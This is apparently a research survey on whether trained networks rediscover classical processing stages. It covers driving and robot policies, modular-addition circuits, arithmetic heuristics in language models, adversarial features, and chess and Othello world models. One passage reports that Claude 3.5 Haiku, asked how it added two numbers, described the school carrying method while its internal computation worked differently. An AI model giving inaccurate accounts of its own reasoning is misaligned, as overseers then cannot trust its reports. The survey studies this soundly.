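Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, trained sparse autoencoders on the class token at many points during training and tracked the layer where each feature was easiest to detect. The deeper layers stabilised earlier than the shallow ones, whereas engineers would build a pipeline from the bottom up. When features moved, mostly early in training, they moved towards earlier layers more often than towards later ones. These results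 suggest that late layers can learn their features before the early ones finish learning theirs. They are still compatible with simple-to-complex processing in the finished network.

Autoencoder results also depend on the type of autoencoder. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) compared six types on vision networks, including several designed to find hierarchies. One of the specialised types, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, scored near chance on measures of whether its hierarchy made sense.

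In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary of 32,000 features for a smaller version of DINOv2 and measured which ones mattered for three tasks. For dividing an image into regions, the important features detected object borders, much like classical edge detectors. For judging distance, the important features fell into three families that match depth cues known from research on human vision.

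For classification, many of the important features were active everywhere in the image except on the object. Such a feature for rabbits would respond to the grass around a rabbit but not to the rabbit. The part model and the bag of features have nothing similar, since both represent a patch by its own contents. A researcher who named the feature after the regions that activate it would probably call it a grass detector, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns of this kind of mistake for features that aren't tied to one place in the image. Fel and colleagues measured importance for simple classifiers trained on top of DINOv2, so their results show which features are useful for a task, but not how DINOv2's own later layers use them.

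## Do end-to-end driving and robot policies represent lanes, objects and keypoints?

A network that drives a car or moves a robot arm, called a policy, replaces a longer pipeline than an image classifier does because it also has to act on what the camera records. Its output is a steering angle or a motor command, so researchers can change the input or something inside the network and measure how the action changes.

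### Steering learned from steering

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes PilotNet, an NVIDIA network trained only on human drivers' steering to predict the steering command from a single front-facing camera image. The researchers wanted to avoid recognising lane markings, guard rails or other cars as separate steps. From about 72 hours of recordings, they kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane. They also added shifted and rotated images, labelled with the steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads.

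Bojarski and colleagues displayed the outputs of the first two layers of their end-to-end driving network. For a picture of an unpaved road, the outputs clearly showed the road's outline, and for a picture of a forest they showed mostly noise. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to detect road outlines by itself. Two pictures are weak evidence, though. The border of a road is an edge, so the usual edge filters of a network trained to recognise dogs might show the same outline.

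The follow-up was a better test. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, computed a mask that marks the "salient" parts of an image. PilotNet has five convolutional layers. At each layer ℓ, they averaged all the filter responses into one map, A_ℓ, and then worked down from the top:

M₅ = A₅, then M_ℓ = enlarge(M_{ℓ+1}) × A_ℓ

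Because the maps are multiplied, a spot stays bright only if the network responds to it at every level. The final mask, scaled to the image size, picked out lane lines and the bases of cars but not the nearly horizontal line of a crosswalk. It also picked out parked cars on a street without lane markings and the grass at the edge of another road.

The calculation never uses the steering output, so by itself the mask shows where the convolutional layers are active and not what controls the car. Bojarski and colleagues tested the second question on 200 images:

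1. They marked every pixel where the mask exceeded a threshold and widened these regions by 30 pixels.
2. They shifted only the marked regions sideways, left the rest of the image in place, and recorded the change in steering.
3. They repeated this with only the unmarked background, and then with the whole image.

Shifting the marked regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

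This is good evidence that PilotNet uses those regions to steer, but it doesn't show that the network represents lanes and cars as separate categories. A classical perception module would label a lane line, a parked car and a strip of grass differently. PilotNet only had to stay on course, and all three mark the edge of the space it can drive in, so it could treat them as the same thing. It didn't control the brakes, so nothing in its training required it to tell a car from a kerb. The experiment also didn't test whether anything like path planning happens between the image and the steering.

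*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) says that NVIDIA avoided human-determined boundaries between steps because information can get lost at them. By the time it was written, the network had switched to producing a whole trajectory.

### Keypoints on a robot arm

A robot that screws a cap onto a bottle needs to know where the bottle is. In the classical design, a vision module estimates the position and a controller moves the arm there. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015) trained one network to map a camera image and the robot's joint readings to torques for the arm's seven joints. The visual part of the network ended in keypoints, which are positions in the image that the network tracks.

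The last convolutional layer produces 32 maps, each recording how strongly one filter responds at each position. A layer called the spatial softmax turns each map into a probability distribution over positions and takes the average position:

s_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ exp(a_i′j′)

x = Σ s_ij x_ij, y = Σ s_ij y_ij

Here a_ij is the response at position (i, j), and x_ij and y_ij are its coordinates in the image. Suppose a map has five positions in a row, with responses 0, 0, 0, 4, 0. The fourth position gets 93% of the weight and the others under 2% each, so the average position is about 3.9, close to the peak. With responses 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, the average is 3, halfway between the two peaks, where the response is 0. The layer works only if each feature appears once in the image, which Levine and colleagues acknowledge is a drastic simplification.

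The 32 pairs of coordinates are all the visual information that the control layers receive. Keypoints in this network are therefore a property of the architecture, and training could only decide what they track. Even that choice had help:

- The first layer's filters started from a network trained on ImageNet.
- The vision layers then learned to predict the position of the target object from about 1,000 images. The robot held the object in its other hand, so it could calculate the true position from its own joints.
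- During the main training, the network learned to copy controllers that had access to the full state, including the object's position.

End-to-end training did change which points the network tracked. The end-to-end network tracked more points on the target object and the robot's arm, and fewer on the background, than the version trained only to predict positions. On the bottle, the position predictor tracked only points on the right edge, while the end-to-end network tracked points on both sides and the cap.

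Levine and colleagues also compared the end-to-end policy with two versions whose vision layers they had trained in advance and then fixed. One passed its keypoints to the control layers. The other passed on only the estimated position of the object, like a classical vision module. With the target in new places, the success rates were:

| Task | End-to-end training | Fixed vision, passing keypoints | Fixed vision, passing a position |
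|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging up a coat hanger | 100% | 87.5% | 58.3% |
| Putting a block into a shape-sorting cube | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Fitting a toy hammer's claw under a nail | 86.7% | 75.0% | 18.3% |
| Screwing on a bottle cap | 83.3% | 58.3% | not reported |

There were only 12 to 60 attempts per task. The position estimates were off by about a centimetre, while many tasks allowed only a few millimetres of error, so a better estimator might have closed part of the gap. Still, the version with a classical interface did worst on every task with a reported figure. The end-to-end network evidently gained from passing on something other than the quantity an engineer would have chosen.

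### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Classical mobile robots build a map, locate themselves on it and plan a route. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, asked whether a network learns to map when nothing in its design encourages it to. They trained simulated agents without cameras to reach a given point in replicas of real houses. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading relative to the start, so they were given their location but had to learn any mapping themselves. Each agent was a general-purpose recurrent network, which carries a memory vector from step to step, and its reward depended only on approaching and reaching the goal.

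In houses they had never been in, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time, mostly by following walls. They had no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision. Ten of the 3,072 memory units were enough for 96% accuracy. Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps.

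In the main experiment, the researchers let a blind agent find its way from S to T, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which was trained to use such memories and started at S. Path efficiency, which is 100% for an agent that always succeeds by the shortest route, was 62.9% for the first agent and 85.0% for the second. Agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path, scored about 13 points lower than those with the trained memory. The transplant worked equally well for the way back from T to S. This suggests that the memory holds more than a list of turns, which would not obviously help in reverse or allow the shortcuts through unvisited space that the second agents took.

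Wijmans and colleagues then trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the memory. The plan's overlap with the true one, measured by the same intersection-over-union score that Bau and colleagues used, averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. The resulting map is rough, and part of it comes from what the decoder learned about houses in general, for example that a wall often has another wall parallel to it. Detours that had led nowhere were harder to decode from the memory than the rest of the path, so the memory seems to hold something between a map and a simplified route.

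The map information could be decoded, and the transplant showed that an agent can navigate by it. But when agents also had a depth camera, the researchers found no conclusive evidence that maps could be decoded. They conjecture that a map emerges only when the task has no easier solution. If so, whether a network rebuilds the mapping stage depends on its sensors as well as its task, and most practical robots may not rebuild it because they have cameras.

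### Right action, wrong reason

A policy can also match its teacher on recorded data without a stage that an engineer would consider essential. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. Its error on recorded data is low, but on the road the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so the network never starts braking.

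The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same failure in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. For Pong, they displayed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks given the previous action predicted the expert's moves on held-out recordings better than networks without it, but played worse.

They found the same pattern in another group's results on simulated driving. Two networks with the same design learned from the same kind of overhead images, and one of them also received the car's past positions:

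| | Error on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The past positions show what the driver has just been doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and notes that earlier tests had added the misleading signal by hand, whereas observation histories contain it naturally.

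Causal confusion shows that a network can predict recorded driving accurately without the classical stages. A network that brakes because of the dashboard light might still contain a decodable representation of the pedestrian. To find out whether a network uses the light or the pedestrian, a researcher has to change one and keep the other fixed.

### Cars and lanes in recent driving models

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examines two recent end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. Both propose or select many possible paths, score each one and choose the best. Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on the layer just before the scoring. In GTRS they found features that responded to a car ahead, with different features for different distances, types and colours of car, and another that responded to yellow road markings at left turns.

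GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying traffic lights. The researchers replaced a feature's value with its average and measured how much each output changed. The car-ahead features affected every output. Their influence on the collision outputs grew substantially for paths that would hit the car in front, as it should. But one of them also affected the traffic-light score, probably because a car close in front often means there is a junction. This is a milder form of the dashboard-light problem, in which the model has a usable representation of the car but also uses it for a score that the car's presence shouldn't affect.

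Suppressing features linked to errors improved the driving scores, so the models use at least some of them. However, the way the models were trained makes these features weaker evidence of rediscovery. During GTRS's training, paths were graded on collisions, lanes and traffic lights, and iPad has auxiliary tasks for mapping and collision prediction. Nobody labelled a "car ahead" feature, but the training targets covered nearly everything such a feature is useful for. PilotNet's detection of road edges is a clearer case of emergence, although the evidence for it is cruder.

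A network may not use information that its training doesn't require. Removing the rear camera from the driving model iPad left the model's features unchanged, and Motzkus and Bernhard found that the camera had no measurable influence on the output.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined two later stages of the pipeline, prediction and planning, and tested whether driving policies predict where other vehicles will go. The policies received the vehicles' positions and a map instead of camera images, and each vehicle had its own vector inside the network, so the policies did not have to learn perception or how to divide the scene into objects.

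In one study, researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained linear probes on driving policies' internal representations to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. These probes predicted better than the same probes trained on the raw input, mostly in easy cases such as vehicles driving straight. Before collisions, however, a policy trained to imitate human drivers showed a clear signal for the dangerous vehicle only in the last second, too late to avoid it. A policy trained by trial and error in simulation showed a similar pattern, though this finding is based on far fewer crashes.

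When all other vehicles were removed, the policies left the road more often and made less progress, even though driving should have been easier. They had evidently come to rely on other traffic for something besides avoiding collisions. The effect shrank with more training data.

To test use, Jeon and colleagues edited one vehicle's vector in an early layer:

g′ = g + α w

Here w is the probe's direction for a chosen future square, and α sets the strength of the edit. Each edit either moved the predicted vehicle into the car's path or corrected a wrong prediction. Another probe in a later layer then read out the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for the trial-and-error policy and 40 of 64 for SMART, a more advanced model that predicts the motion of several vehicles together.

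This is the best evidence here for a link between two classical stages, because editing the prediction changes the plan. However, the researchers measured the plan with a probe, not by how the car then drove. The experiment also can't establish the order of the two stages. An edit to an early layer can only affect later ones, so the experiment would have found prediction "before" planning in any network where the two are connected.

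### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output robot movements. Most of their knowledge of objects comes from training done before they learn to control robots. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), which uses linear probes to monitor the robot model π0.5 while it runs, notes that many of these policies are built on vision-language models, and that π0.5 is built on Google's PaliGemma. If a probe finds a representation of a bowl in such a policy, that representation probably didn't come from learning to move the robot.

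Predictions about the consequences of actions are a better candidate for something that robot training adds. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) probed four layers of the open-weights model OpenVLA for information about how one state of the scene turns into a later one. The probes worked best on the middle layers. Nonlinear probes were never significantly better than linear ones in 48 comparisons, so the information seems to be encoded simply. The classical robot pipeline also puts a model of the world between perception and action, but these probes show only where the information is easiest to read.

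Some internal directions control behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) used a relative of the logit lens, projecting the activity of the feed-forward layers onto the model's vocabulary. It found directions for concepts such as speed and direction of movement, and changing their activity altered the robot's actions in real time, without retraining. These directions have meanings drawn from language, whereas a classical controller represents speed and direction as measured quantities in an explicit model of the robot's motion. Pushing a robot towards "fast" doesn't show that the network calculates a velocity.

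Methods used to look for such features can also discard relevant information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that, in five vision-language-action models, averaging activations over all the image patches and words destroyed information needed for the action. The averaged activations could still be reconstructed accurately, so checking only the reconstruction would not have revealed the loss.

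In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes decoded grounding, the link between the words of an instruction and the things in the scene, with over 99% accuracy. The paper therefore attributes the models' failures to the later step of turning that information into an action. This may be right, but a probe can decode the instruction simply because it is part of the input. If the grounding is intact, patching it in from a run with a different instruction should send the robot to a different object. If the robot still reaches for the same one, the later layers are not using it.

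## When do networks solve a task in a way no engineer designed?

It is hard to tell whether a network has found a different way to parse a sentence or drive a car, because nobody can write down the full procedure people use for either. People do have exact procedures for adding numbers, so a researcher can examine the internals of a network that adds and check whether it uses one of them. The best-studied networks that use a different procedure are small ones trained on modular addition.

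### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition works like a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so (10 + 3) mod 12 = 1. An engineer would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the result was 12 or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The network received the two numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no hint that 5 comes after 4, and learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

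It learned to place the numbers on circles. A modulus of 5 is small enough to show the method by hand. Neighbouring numbers are then 360°/5 = 72° apart, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. To compute (3 + 4) mod 5:

1. *Turn each number into a point*, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 3 becomes (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 becomes (0.31, −0.95).

2. *Add the angles* with two identities from school trigonometry:

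   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is the point (−0.81, 0.59). Its angle is 216° + 288° = 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of the number 2.

3. *Score every candidate answer c* by the cosine of the difference between that angle and the angle of c. The cosine is 1 when the two coincide and lower everywhere else.

The full turn disappears by itself, so the network never has to check whether the sum has passed the modulus. But one circle separates the candidates poorly. With a modulus of 113, the numbers next to the right answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the answer itself. The network therefore uses several circles at once and adds up their scores. On a second circle for modulus 5, neighbouring numbers are 144° apart instead of 72°:

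| Candidate answer | Score on circle 1 | Score on circle 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five circles. A formula with only the five corresponding cosines explained 95% of the variation in its output scores. Deleting any one of the five from the output raised the error sharply, while deleting everything except the five reduced it by 70%. These results show that the network uses the circles, in addition to their being decodable, and few networks have passed such a strict test.

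Before developing this method, the network spent about 1,400 passes through the data memorising the training pairs. The circles then formed while its performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. That performance jumped only after about 9,400 passes, as the network lost the memorised answers. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

### A second way round the circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the Clock and reported another, the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example, the midpoint of 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77), at 252°, halfway between their angles. Doubling 252° gives 504° again, so the direction of the midpoint determines the answer. The pairs 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 3 + 4 all have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network has to work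 out which line a midpoint is nearest to. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

The Clock has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a network can make from ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two scores for a candidate c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

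Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor weakens the Pizza algorithm because it shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. More circles make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a network to its main circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

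That network used constant attention. On each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues found a sharp switch from Pizza-like to Clock-like networks as they gradually increased attention. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or twisted curves, which nobody has explained in the same detail.

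It is now in doubt whether trained networks use the Clock. For *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the signals entering the neurons, one circle at a time. In both the "Clock" and the "Pizza" network, these signals formed the filled disc that averaging produces, not the ring that adding angles would give. The two designs also showed almost no difference across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

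If that account is right, Nanda and colleagues correctly identified the circles and the peak at the answer but probably misdescribed the step in between. Their deletion tests couldn't have caught the mistake, because they tested waves in a + b, which both methods produce.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and argue that all these networks carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By the exact theorem, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates that lie close together on that circle, and only the right answer is in every set. This works even when the modulus is prime and can't be split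 into smaller factors.

### Column addition and what language models do instead

Column addition is a small pipeline that adds the units, writes down a digit, passes a carry to the tens and repeats. Language models are trained on many descriptions of it, but they receive numbers in a form that doesn't suit it. Llama 3 8B, for example, receives every whole number below 1,000 as a single symbol, so the digits are not separate in its input.

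In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find the parts of this model that matter for short problems such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the feed-forward layers in the upper half of the network then produce the answer. A linear probe could read the answer at that position only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

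Many of these neurons follow narrow rules. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to an even first number or to a number in a certain range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of certain answers. As an invented example, suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It resembles the overlapping sets of candidates in modular addition, but the rules are more varied and less orderly.

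The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types, each defined by a rule, and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem caused a much larger drop. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from its training, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, even in the earliest snapshot that could do arithmetic. The heuristics were therefore the main mechanism from early on, and the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

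Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types by looking at the neurons, so the categories are human-made. They also warn that models that read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

Other work has found more of the school method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which despite its name is about ordinary sums, reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. In one test, the model computes 347 + 231 = 578 while the researchers replace the activity of its units circuit with activity from 347 + 415 = 762. The answer should become 572 if that circuit controls only the last digit, or 582 if it also passes on a carry, as in column addition. The paper concludes that sums with carries use the same digit-by-digit mechanisms. This doesn't rule out heuristics, since a neuron that promotes answers ending in 8 could easily belong to a units circuit.

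*The Shape of Addition* (2026) also trained probes for the carry and for each column's sum, and attributed wrong digits to carry errors. For example, it interpreted a digit that was one too low as a missed carry. This assumes that the model added the column's own digits correctly, so part of the evidence for an internal carry depends on how errors are interpreted.

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), leading models from 2025 added long numbers badly, and most of their mistakes were of two types. They either shifted one number out of alignment with the other or got a carry wrong where a column summed to exactly 9 or 10. These two types made up 87.9% of the errors for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that estimates whether a column overflows would make such carry errors, because 9 and 10 are the borderline sums, whereas a procedure that adds exact digits would handle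 9 as reliably as 5.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path roughly estimates the sum. Another works like a lookup table, with a feature that is active when the numbers end in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, 95 is the only answer that fits both paths.

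When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, whereas it learned to add by predicting the right answer. So a model's account of its steps can describe the classical pipeline even when the network does something else.

### Patterns that people cannot see

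Many image networks favour texture over shape, but people can at least see texture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks also use patterns people cannot see. Adversarial examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues attributed them to features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted by small changes to the image, whereas many researchers had treated them as a malfunction.

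For a choice between dog (y = +1) and cat (y = −1), let f(x) be the value of a feature for image x. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ that is too small to notice:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets only the first condition. To show that networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs slightly until a network put them in a wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. A picture labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures, all of which looked mislabelled to people, and it classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that real cats and dogs also have.

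No classical vision system had a stage for these patterns, and methods that match units to labelled concepts, such as Bau and colleagues' method, would miss them.

Two other findings qualify the result. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images, and for most images they did much better than chance. People who look for it can therefore see at least some of what networks respond to in these images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. If that is the main cause, adversarial examples are weaker evidence of invisible patterns in the world and stronger evidence of crowding inside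 the network. But crowding alone would not easily explain why a network trained on the relabelled pictures does well on real ones.

### Chess concepts, old and new

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed its network for a broad range of human chess concepts and recorded when in training, and in which layers, each could be decoded. The network picked up many of them between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and arrived at much of human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. These concepts are a clear case of emergence because nobody supplied them, though the probes show only that they can be decoded.

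*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero, looked for concepts new to humans. It found that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack. It then extracted concepts from the network without using human labels and kept only those that were new by this measure and that another AI program could learn from examples. It presented each concept as a set of chess positions rather than a definition, since there was no word for it.

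Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving others of the same kind. Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement could be from practice. But the experiment shows that people can learn a concept that is absent from human theory, so a solution no engineer designed can still be understandable. The two studies also show that one network can contain both familiar and unfamiliar concepts, though the first study alone would have suggested that the program simply rediscovers human chess.

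### A board inside a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move flips every line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the board or the rules. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so predicting them required no strategy. The task also didn't require the network to output the positions of the discs.

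Probes could nevertheless read the state of the board from the network's middle layers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This differs slightly from how people would record the game, but it contains the same information. It suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Editing the board state encoded in the network changes the moves it predicts, so the network uses that encoding.

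*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites 2024 work that found the same network's model of the board to be fragmented, and Nikankin and colleagues cite that work as showing that the network predicts legal moves with many heuristics. One such heuristic might be that B4 is legal if C4 holds an opponent's disc and D4 holds one's own. Enough local rules like this would cover nearly every position in the training games without the network ever combining them into a general rule about lines of discs.

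Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, developed a way to detect this kind of patchwork from outside. They considered worlds that consist of a limited number of states with fixed rules for moving between them, including board games, logic puzzles and street maps. A theorem from the study of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, identifies a state by what can follow it. This gives two conditions for a coherent model:

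- If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- If they lead to different states, the network should allow some continuation after one that it doesn't allow after the other.

Two drivers who reach the same junction by different routes should have the same turns open to them. If a network allows a left turn after one route but not the other, it is tracking something other than the junction. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did well on existing tests of world models were far less coherent when tested for this kind of consistency, and that they could fail when the task changed slightly. A network can therefore predict a legal next step almost every time without having one consistent map.

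### Does a strange method matter?

Those who believe that networks rediscover the old stages can reply that most of these cases concern methods, while the classical pipeline defined its stages by their outputs. Engineers often replaced the method inside a stage. For example, a part-of-speech tagger built from hand-written rules and one built from statistics are the same stage as long as both output tags. McCracken and colleagues make a similar distinction between an abstract algorithm and its implementation. Two programs that search a road network level by level use the same algorithm, even if one stores the junctions in a list and the other in a queue.

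For Othello, the reply is largely right. The network received neither the board state nor a training target for it, yet it computes the board state, which a programmer would have chosen to track, and uses it. If the network computes the board from hundreds of local rules, that affects how reliable the representation is, but not what it represents.

In modular addition, the only familiar quantity is the final answer, which the network was trained to produce. An engineer would first compute the ordinary sum, 7 in the example, and then subtract to get 2. On the network's circle, 7 and 2 are the same point, so this method never computes the ordinary sum as a separate step. A strong enough probe could still calculate that sum from the two inputs, which the network also represents, and a researcher might then report a stage that doesn't exist. The reply is even weaker for non-robust image features,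 since people had no name for the quantity.

Carries in language models are harder to classify. A model that gets carries right except when a column sums to 9 or 10 may be computing a rough estimate of the sum, which gives the right carry in easy cases. Probes trained on ordinary sums would decode a "carry" with high accuracy from either the estimate or a true carry. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to test the probe only on borderline columns, where the estimate can give the wrong carry, and then edit the decoded value to see whether the next digit changes by exactly one.

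## Why would different networks arrive at the same intermediate representations?

Many networks trained separately on modular addition learned to use circles, a method that no engineer had designed. Networks can therefore match each other without matching the engineers' stages, and a good explanation of one kind of match may not explain the other. Most of the available theory concerns matches among networks, which it attributes to regularities in the data, symmetries or difficulty in the task, the architecture, or the data and habits that the networks' designers share.

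### Regularities in the data

Image networks trained for different tasks tend to learn edge filters in their first layer. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained similar filters without training for any task. They described each small patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns:

I(x, y) ≈ Σ a_i φ_i(x, y)

Here φ_i is a pattern that all patches share, and a_i is the amount of it in one patch. Their algorithm adjusted the patterns and the amounts to minimise

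E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(a_i / σ)

The left-hand part is the error in the description. The right-hand part is a penalty for spreading the description over many patterns, with λ and σ as constants. One penalty they tried was S(x) = log(1 + x²). With σ = 1, the amounts 1 and 1 give a total penalty of about 1.39, while 1.41 and 0 give only 1.10, although their squares add up to the same total. The algorithm therefore tends to use a few patterns strongly, which is why the method is called sparse coding.

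Olshausen and Field fitted 192 patterns to 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes. The patterns started as random noise, and nearly all of them became short striped edges, each with its own position, angle and width. Neurons in the first visual area of the brain respond to similar patterns.

To test whether the method recovers structure that is in the images, they also ran it on artificial images made from known ingredients, such as isolated pixels or wide gratings. It recovered the ingredients each time, so different data produce different features, as this explanation requires. But the edges came from the preference for sparse descriptions as well as from the photographs. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, gave patterns that covered the whole patch and mostly looked nothing like edges.

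Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar argument about meaning. They consider contrastive learners, networks trained to tell pairs of things that occurred together from random pairs. In an idealised setting, the best such network gives two things a and b the similarity

K(a, b) = log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ]

plus a constant. If "orange" occurs in 1% of all passages but in 4% of those that contain "red", K is log 4, or about 1.4. If every scene had exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and in words, and an image network and a text network would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues checked this with colours. How often colours occur together in images, and how language models represent colour words, both gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive. Colours are a favourable case.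 Nobody can photograph the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example that Huh and colleagues give themselves.

### Symmetries in the task

Some features may come from what a network has to ignore. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) studies invariant networks, whose output stays the same when the input changes in certain ways. Suppose the input is a ring of d numbers, and turning the ring by one step must not change the output. A unit in this network multiplies the inputs by its weights W(0), …, W(d − 1), adds up the results and applies a non-linear function to the sum.

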